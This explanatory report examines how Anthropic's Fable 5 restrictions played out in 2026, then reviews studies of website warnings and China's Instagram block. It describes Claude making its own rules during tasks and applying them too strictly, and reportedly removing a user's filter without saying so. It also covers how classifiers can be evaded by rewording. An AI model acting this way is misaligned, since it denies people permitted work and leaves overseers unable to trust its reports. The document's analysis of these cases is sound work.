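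Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also raises the concern that hidden measures could mislead academic researchers. Suppose a university group tests how well Fable 5 can design a training system, and the model does badly. The result could reflect the model's real ability or the hidden measures. If the group publishes the result as a measure of ability, other researchers may underestimate what the unrestricted model can do.

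Testers can manage this problem when the fallback is visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. The company published a blended score that included the replies from Opus. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one of which included the fallback answers. If the model's answers had been silently degraded instead, neither company could have known which results to treat separately.

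### The reversal

Late on 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic announced it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did, and users would see a notice every time. A spokesperson apologised, telling Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to describe the new arrangement.

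According to the revised card, when a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, Opus automatically answers in place of the original model, and the user learns which model replied. In the API, the system blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason with a category, although developers can choose automatic fallback instead.

The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the visible notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. By contrast, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, though it still calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

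There was little time to see how people would react to the visible version, because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 after a US export-control order on 12 June. It brought the model back around the start of July.

### Why visible safeguards may need to block more

In a post that Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained why it originally chose an invisible safeguard. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives.

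A simplified classifier makes the reasoning easier to follow. It gives each request a score and flags those above a threshold t. A person with a forbidden aim who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice no longer appears. Let d be the amount by which rewording can lower the score while keeping the request useful. To catch the reworded request as well, the developer has to lower the threshold to

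t − d

The classifier will then also flag harmless requests that score between t − d and t. If harmful requests score at least 0.8 and rewording can lower this by 0.3, the threshold has to fall to 0.5, and a harmless question that scores 0.6 gets blocked. Without notice, the person doesn't know which wording worked, so d is likely to be smaller and the threshold can stay higher.

In red-teaming tests by Asif and colleagues, the attacking program succeeded less often when it could not see the agent's responses, which supports the premise that feedback helps attackers. But that program lost all feedback, whereas a user of the hidden version of Fable 5 would still have received a reply. Someone who asked for code to train a model could have run it and compared it with another model's code, so degraded answers make probing slower and less certain but still possible.

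Anthropic did not publish false-positive rates for the hidden and visible versions, so outsiders cannot check how large the trade-off was. Its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The revised system card still describes the classifiers for AI development as narrow and unlikely to affect most AI research.

### School biology in July

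The biology restriction had been visible from the start, and it was very broad. On 10 June, a journalist for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and triggered a switch to the weaker model. The question got a normal reply by the time the journalist's article appeared.

When Fable 5 returned in July, people posted screenshots on X of questions it had flagged. NDTV Profit (2026) reported complaints about flagged questions on mitochondria, open problems in cancer research and how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. Users were surprised because schools teach much of this material, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

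In the mitochondria example, the user received a basic answer with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message, but NDTV Profit described the model as refusing to answer. The notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now" and warned that they might flag safe, routine work. Such a notice can evidently lead people to treat a reply as a refusal even when the reply answers the question. Anyone who tested the product by reading only the model's text would have missed this effect.

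### The August revision and the missing false-positive rate

On 7 August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Useful and dangerous work can look alike in biology. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the model by weeks or months, so it accepted many false positives instead.

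Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, which by then was Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

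The 85% figure is the reduction in all biology fallbacks, including those Anthropic considers correct. Anthropic did not report the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags. Out of every 100 fallbacks at launch, about 15 would remain after the update. If the new classifier still flagged everything it was meant to flag, then roughly speaking, at most 15 of the original 100 were correct, and at least 85 were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. That would make the July complaints well founded. However, Anthropic says only that the new classifier "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, so some of the 85 may be requests that it should still have flagged.

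Anthropic loosened the filters again with Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports early company figures in which Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. These percentages count correct and mistaken blocks together. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

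The loosening affected classifiers, so it is no evidence that Anthropic trained the chat model to refuse less.

### The sabotage accusations of November

On 24 November, the developer Pietro Schirano claimed on X that Claude tried to sabotage machine-learning research at every stage. He had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that sent this research to other models. In a Reddit thread about his complaint, many users reported similar experiences and suspected that Anthropic was holding back competitors.

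Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company did not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", that is, when the model responds to a user. But he added that during training Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, such as writing kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips. This made the model about as capable in those areas as Opus 5.5.

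Reducing a model's skill through training requires no classifier and leaves no boundary to probe, because the model performs worse however a request is worded. It also affects every user who needs the skill, including those with harmless projects. These users receive no refusal or notice, and a poor answer looks like an ordinary failure. Developers can therefore restrict a category of requests without raising the refusal rate.

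Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper AI, asked Claude to build filters for race and IQ. He said it silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and sabotaged the model for estimating IQ. In the record he posted, Claude appears to agree to the race filter, remove it later and fail to report the change. Pearl notes that this reading depends on Kozloski's description being accurate. Some people on X were more troubled by the product he was trying to build than by Claude's alleged behavior.

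In a longer reply published on 27 November, Arbus wrote, "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too strictly. Users could ask Claude to review and remove these rules. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic had seen the problem in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work.

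The denial is plausible, but the public evidence cannot confirm it. Schirano's and Kozloski's posts describe outcomes that could come from a deliberate limit, an overcautious agent or an ordinary mistake. A fair test would give Claude and other models both AI research tasks and equally hard programming tasks from other fields, then have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Even a clear weakness in AI research would not prove sabotage, because Anthropic has said it limited some of those skills.

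The June policy made the accusations easier to believe. Arbus complained that old screenshots of the system card were circulating again in November. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) presented the hidden restriction as current, more than five months after Anthropic withdrew it.

### What a company gains and loses by hiding a restriction

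A hidden restriction doesn't interrupt users with a notice or leave them wondering why an innocent question counts as dangerous, and it may allow the company to leave more harmless requests alone. If the 0.03% estimate was right, the hidden limit on Fable 5 would have affected very few people, whereas the visible biology filter annoyed many.

The cost of each mistake is higher, though. A biologist who sees a notice can rephrase the question, use another model or complain. A programmer with an unmarked, degraded answer may spend days looking for a fault in their own work. Suppose that a visible filter wrongly flags 10,000 requests and costs each user one minute, while a hidden one wrongly flags only 300 but costs each user eight hours. The totals are

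- visible: 10,000 × 1 minute ≈ 167 hours
- hidden: 300 × 8 hours = 2,400 hours

The figures are invented, but they show why a low false-positive rate isn't enough to justify the hidden version. In arguing for that version, Anthropic compared the number of mistakes but not how much each would harm the person affected.

People who learn that a company has hidden one restriction may suspect others. They may also start to distrust answers in the 99.97% of traffic that the policy was never meant to affect, because a user who gets a weak answer cannot tell whether it belongs to the other 0.03%. The events of November fit this pattern, although Anthropic had already faced complaints earlier in 2026 about unannounced changes to its programming tool, Claude Code. Nobody measured users' trust before and after June.

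Visible restrictions cause a different problem, because they make complaints easy to publicize. A user can screenshot the notice, blame the category it names, and post that "the model won't discuss caterpillars." But notices also help people find errors. In July, users could point to particular biology questions because the product had flagged them, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier a month later. The company had promised improvements at launch, so the complaints may not have caused the revision.

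In June, Anthropic announced a restriction but hid when it applied. Critics knew enough to object to the policy but not enough to check whether it had affected them. This combination may be the worst for trust, though an entirely secret policy would probably have caused even more anger if someone had discovered it.

### Attention without a measure

None of the accounts of these disputes includes a count of posts, searches or news articles over time. The closest thing to a measurement is the number of comments and downvotes on OpenAI's Reddit post, which covers one forum and several grievances. For Fable 5, the reports rely on quotations and screenshots, which show that people paid attention to the restrictions but not how many did.

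Screenshots are also a selective sample. People share the most absurd examples, and some have other reasons to post. One account quoted by NDTV Profit used the biology complaints to advertise a rival AI service that would answer questions about "natural cures". Measuring salience would require daily counts of posts and searches about the restricted category, with duplicates removed, from before the restriction until well after it. It would also require a comparison with an ordinary model launch, since a new flagship model attracts attention even without a dispute.

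Public attention can also increase the number of attempts. After seeing the caterpillar screenshots, some people probably typed the question themselves to find out whether Fable 5 would flag it. A journalist who asks a frontier model "What is protein?" while writing about its filters is probably testing them. In a company's logs, these tests would look like more people wanting help with school biology.

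## Warnings and blocks on websites and their effect on further attempts

Most studies of chatbots don't measure whether refusing a request changes how often people try again. Some studies of websites do measure the effect of warnings and blocks on further attempts, although these restrictions differ from a chatbot's refusal in important ways. Warnings on a fake pornography site turned many visitors away, whereas China's sudden block on Instagram led many people to install software that also gave them access to other banned sites.

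### Warnings on a decoy website

Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues built a working fitness website and advertised it to young Australian men on social media. The site carried a fake advert for "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger. The advert stood in for child sexual abuse material, which the researchers could not legally or ethically use.

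Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, studied 419 people who clicked on this advert. They randomly assigned people to go straight to the entrance page of a fake pornography site or to see one of four warnings first. The warning filled the screen until the visitor left or chose to go on. Visitors who clicked "enter" on the entrance page saw a message saying the site was down for maintenance. None of the participants knew they were in an experiment.

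The team used the same design twice more. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised free pornography for men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Their warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, again used "barely legal" pornography and compared a deterrent warning with therapeutic ones.

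| Experiment | People | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, four warnings | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62% |
| Image-sharing site, two warnings | 528 | 60% | 38% to 43% |
| "Barely legal" site, deterrent and therapeutic warnings | 474 | about three quarters | 35% to 47% |

In the first experiment, the most effective warnings said that police can trace internet addresses or that the material may be illegal. The therapeutic warnings in the last experiment also worked well, so an explicit threat may not be essential. On this subject, though, even an offer of help may remind people that they could be breaking the law.

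CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates the warnings "Effective" on the basis of the first two experiments. The size of the effect is less certain than that rating suggests. In the image-sharing experiment, 177 people saw a text warning. Of these, 98 went on to the entrance page and 76 tried to enter. If they had tried at the same rate as the group without a warning, about 106 would have done so, so the warning seems to have stopped about 30 people. Some of them may have turned back because of the extra screen rather than its message. The researchers did not check this by testing a neutral screen with a "continue" button.

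The group sizes are also odd. The group without a warning had 102 people, and the other two had 177 and 249. Prichard and colleagues explain that their randomisation method did not guarantee equal groups. But if each person had been equally likely to join any group, each would have had about 176 members, and chance would rarely have shifted that by more than about 20. Either the probabilities were unequal, which would do no harm, or some records went missing after assignment, which could bias the comparison.

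The first and last experiments may not be fully independent either. The odds ratios that Prichard and colleagues report for the last experiment imply that 27 of the 100 people who saw no warning turned back. The first experiment had the same figures, so both may have used the same comparison group.

Among people who reached the entrance page of the image-sharing site, 78% of those who had seen the text warning tried to enter, compared with 64% of those who had seen no warning. The warning had already turned away the less determined visitors, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it caused a backlash. Any backlash was smaller than the deterrent effect, because fewer people tried to enter overall. The experiments don't show whether the men who turned back looked for similar material elsewhere.

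### The reThink warning on Pornhub

In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to people in the UK who searched with terms linked to child sexual abuse material. The site told them that such material is illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot with prewritten replies that referred people to the same service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed search data up to August 2023.

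The share of searches that triggered the warning fell over the period. The evaluators also compared the same month across three years, which reduces the effect of seasonal differences.

| Month | What people saw | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Reworded warning, chatbot switched off for most of the month | 0.088% |

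If the chatbot had caused the whole fall between 2021 and 2022, switching it off should have brought the rate back to about 0.101%, but the rate rose only about a third of the way. Even that rise may not be due to switching off the chatbot, since the site had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before the switch-off.

The effect of the warning itself is harder to judge because the search data begin almost five months after it appeared. The Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that operated the chatbot, says in *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* (2024) that the trial demonstrated a reduction in searches. Scanlan and colleagues also believe the project reduced searches, but accept that other factors may have contributed.

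Almost 82% of the browser sessions with a warning had only one. The evaluators take this as a sign that people stopped, but many might have made only one such search anyway, especially if they had used an ambiguous term or typed it by accident. It is also hard to tell from chatbot conversation logs whether a refusal made someone stop.

The session counts also show how the chance of another flagged search changed with each warning:

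- after one warning, 18% of sessions triggered another
- after two warnings, 29% triggered another
- after three warnings, 40% triggered another

This rise doesn't show that warnings provoked people, because those who give up easily drop out first, leaving more persistent people. Longer sessions also give people more chances to trigger a warning. Sessions with one warning averaged 25 searches, and those with two averaged 45.

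Sessions that began with a flagged search often continued with other videos on the site. The data do not show whether the same people searched for abuse material on another website or device, and a new device counts as a new session.

Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information and at least 68 contacts with the helpline. Interest fell most clearly after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message. Some who contacted the helpline feared they were on a police watch list. Others were angry and wanted the staff to remove the warning so they could carry on.

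Interviews with offenders give less reason to think that warnings deter people. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants said they had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one ignored it. But such interviews leave out anyone a warning stopped from offending.

### China's sudden block on Instagram

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. To keep using it, people needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes internet traffic through a computer abroad. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied what people did next, using posts with location tags, app rankings and page views.

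The block cut the average number of people in the study's sample posting on Instagram from mainland China by almost half, from 6,368 a day to 3,376. Still, a surprisingly large number of people found a way round it. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place in the Chinese iPhone download rankings.

A VPN also gives access to other blocked sites. On the day of the block, the number of new Twitter accounts in the mainland sample rose by more than 600%, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia received about 160,000 more views than before, and people soon began to read about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people learn to get round a block to reach one thing and then find they can reach much else.

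The protests could also have drawn people to Twitter, but they had begun three days earlier without a similar rise, and Twitter use in Hong Kong itself didn't jump. New users mostly followed entertainment or sports accounts first, and only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics. By their second day, they mentioned it about as often as established users. The exact numbers are less certain, because few people tag their location and the Wikipedia figures include readers outside China.

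People may also circumvent censorship more often when nothing new has been blocked. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found such an increase during the pandemic, when people followed the news more closely. An increase in circumvention is therefore weak evidence of a backlash unless researchers can rule out a rise in demand for information.

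### When people notice censorship and resist it

Roberts (2020), in *Resilience to Online Censorship*, argues that to resist censorship, people must be aware of it, have a reason to want the information, and have the means to get it. A censor can therefore succeed without making information impossible to reach. If a page loads slowly or appears far down a list of results, many readers won't suspect censorship, and others won't think the page worth the effort.

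Twitter use before the Instagram block shows that even a small obstacle can deter many people. VPNs were not very hard to get, yet Hobbs and Roberts estimate that Hong Kong had about 65 times as many daily Twitter posters per internet user as mainland China. The Open Technology Fund points out that Instagram users could have installed a VPN earlier but did so only after the block, which gave them a reason to.

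The Streisand effect is another idea often used to explain a backlash. It occurs when an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. In a later case, French intelligence reportedly demanded that part of a French Wikipedia article be removed, and the article then became the site's most-viewed page.

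Psychological reactance is a person's resistance to losing a freedom, which can make them want something more because someone has withheld it. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. A person can react this way even when the refusal is private.

The gateway effect can occur without publicity or a stronger desire for the blocked material. Instagram lost users after the block, so overall interest in it did not rise. Many of those who installed a VPN just wanted to keep using Instagram as they had before.

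A chatbot's logs would look different under each of these explanations. A Streisand effect would bring in people who had never asked about the refused topic, while reactance would make people the model had refused try harder. With a gateway effect, users might make fewer attempts in the original product while using a less restricted model for several refused topics.

### Why some restrictions deter and others backfire

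People are more likely to stop if they accept the reason for a restriction. A man who comes across a site that may show minors might agree with the warning, but few Instagram users would have thought that sharing holiday photos was wrong. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* reports a randomised trial on an online communication platform. Warnings about sexual predation reduced risky behaviour among high-risk women for 12 weeks but had no effect on men. Acceptance may also explain this difference. The researchers suggest that women took the warnings more seriously because they are more often victims, although the trial did not test this.

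Fear of consequences may be another difference between the cases. Several of the Australian warnings mentioned crime, arrest or police tracking, whereas the Chinese authorities did not punish people for using a VPN at the time.

Habit makes people more likely to keep using a site after a warning or block. The men who clicked on the fake advert had no history with that site, so they lost nothing familiar by leaving. The people who kept using Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who gave up, so they had more to lose.

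An easy alternative can make a restriction appear more effective than it is, because people may accept a substitute or get the same thing elsewhere. After the UK introduced age checks for pornography sites, some young adults in *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults’ Psychosexual Responses* said they watched less because the checks were too much trouble, while others said they used a VPN or sites based abroad. A British site that counted only its own visitors would have recorded fewer visits from both groups.

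These differences plausibly explain the results, but no experiment has varied all of them. The warning studies and the Instagram study also differ in country, subject and type of restriction, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

### How far this applies to a chatbot refusal

A chatbot refusal usually carries little threat, so the warning experiments may overstate how much refusals deter people. But visitors to the decoy site could dismiss the warning with one click, and many still turned back. A refused chatbot user has to think of a new wording, which may not work. That small effort, rather than fear, could explain why only about one refusal in ten in the chatbot logs led to another attempt in the same conversation.

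The reThink warning is more like a chatbot refusal than the decoy site is, because it responded to what people typed and they could reword the search at once. But it concerned material that is illegal to view. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary medical question has no reason to accept a refusal or fear trying again, so over-refusals will probably annoy people more than the warning did and deter them less.

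A refusal is also private, so it can't produce a Streisand effect unless someone publicises it, as people did with the biology questions that Claude Fable 5 flagged.

The Instagram case suggests that the timing of a restriction matters. When a chatbot suddenly stops helping with a task, people who relied on it have more reason to look for a replacement than if it had never helped, because few people would then have built a habit around using it for that task. Finding a replacement is easier than installing a VPN, since it may only require opening another company's chatbot in a new browser tab.

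Some people might move to an open model with no safety training. They could then get help with every category of request that their old chatbot refused, not only the one that made them leave. This gateway effect would matter most if the original refusal had prevented little harm. Nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

There also seems to be no published experiment, including from 2025 or 2026, on whether a chatbot's refusal causes reactance, that is, makes people want the refused information more. Ratings of frustration don't measure this.

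An experiment could randomly give people either a policy refusal or a message that the service is temporarily unavailable, then offer both groups another way to look up the answer. Neither group would have received the information, so a difference in how many looked it up would come from the reason they were given. If more people looked it up after the policy refusal, reactance would be one explanation. Another would be that people in the other group were waiting for the service to return.
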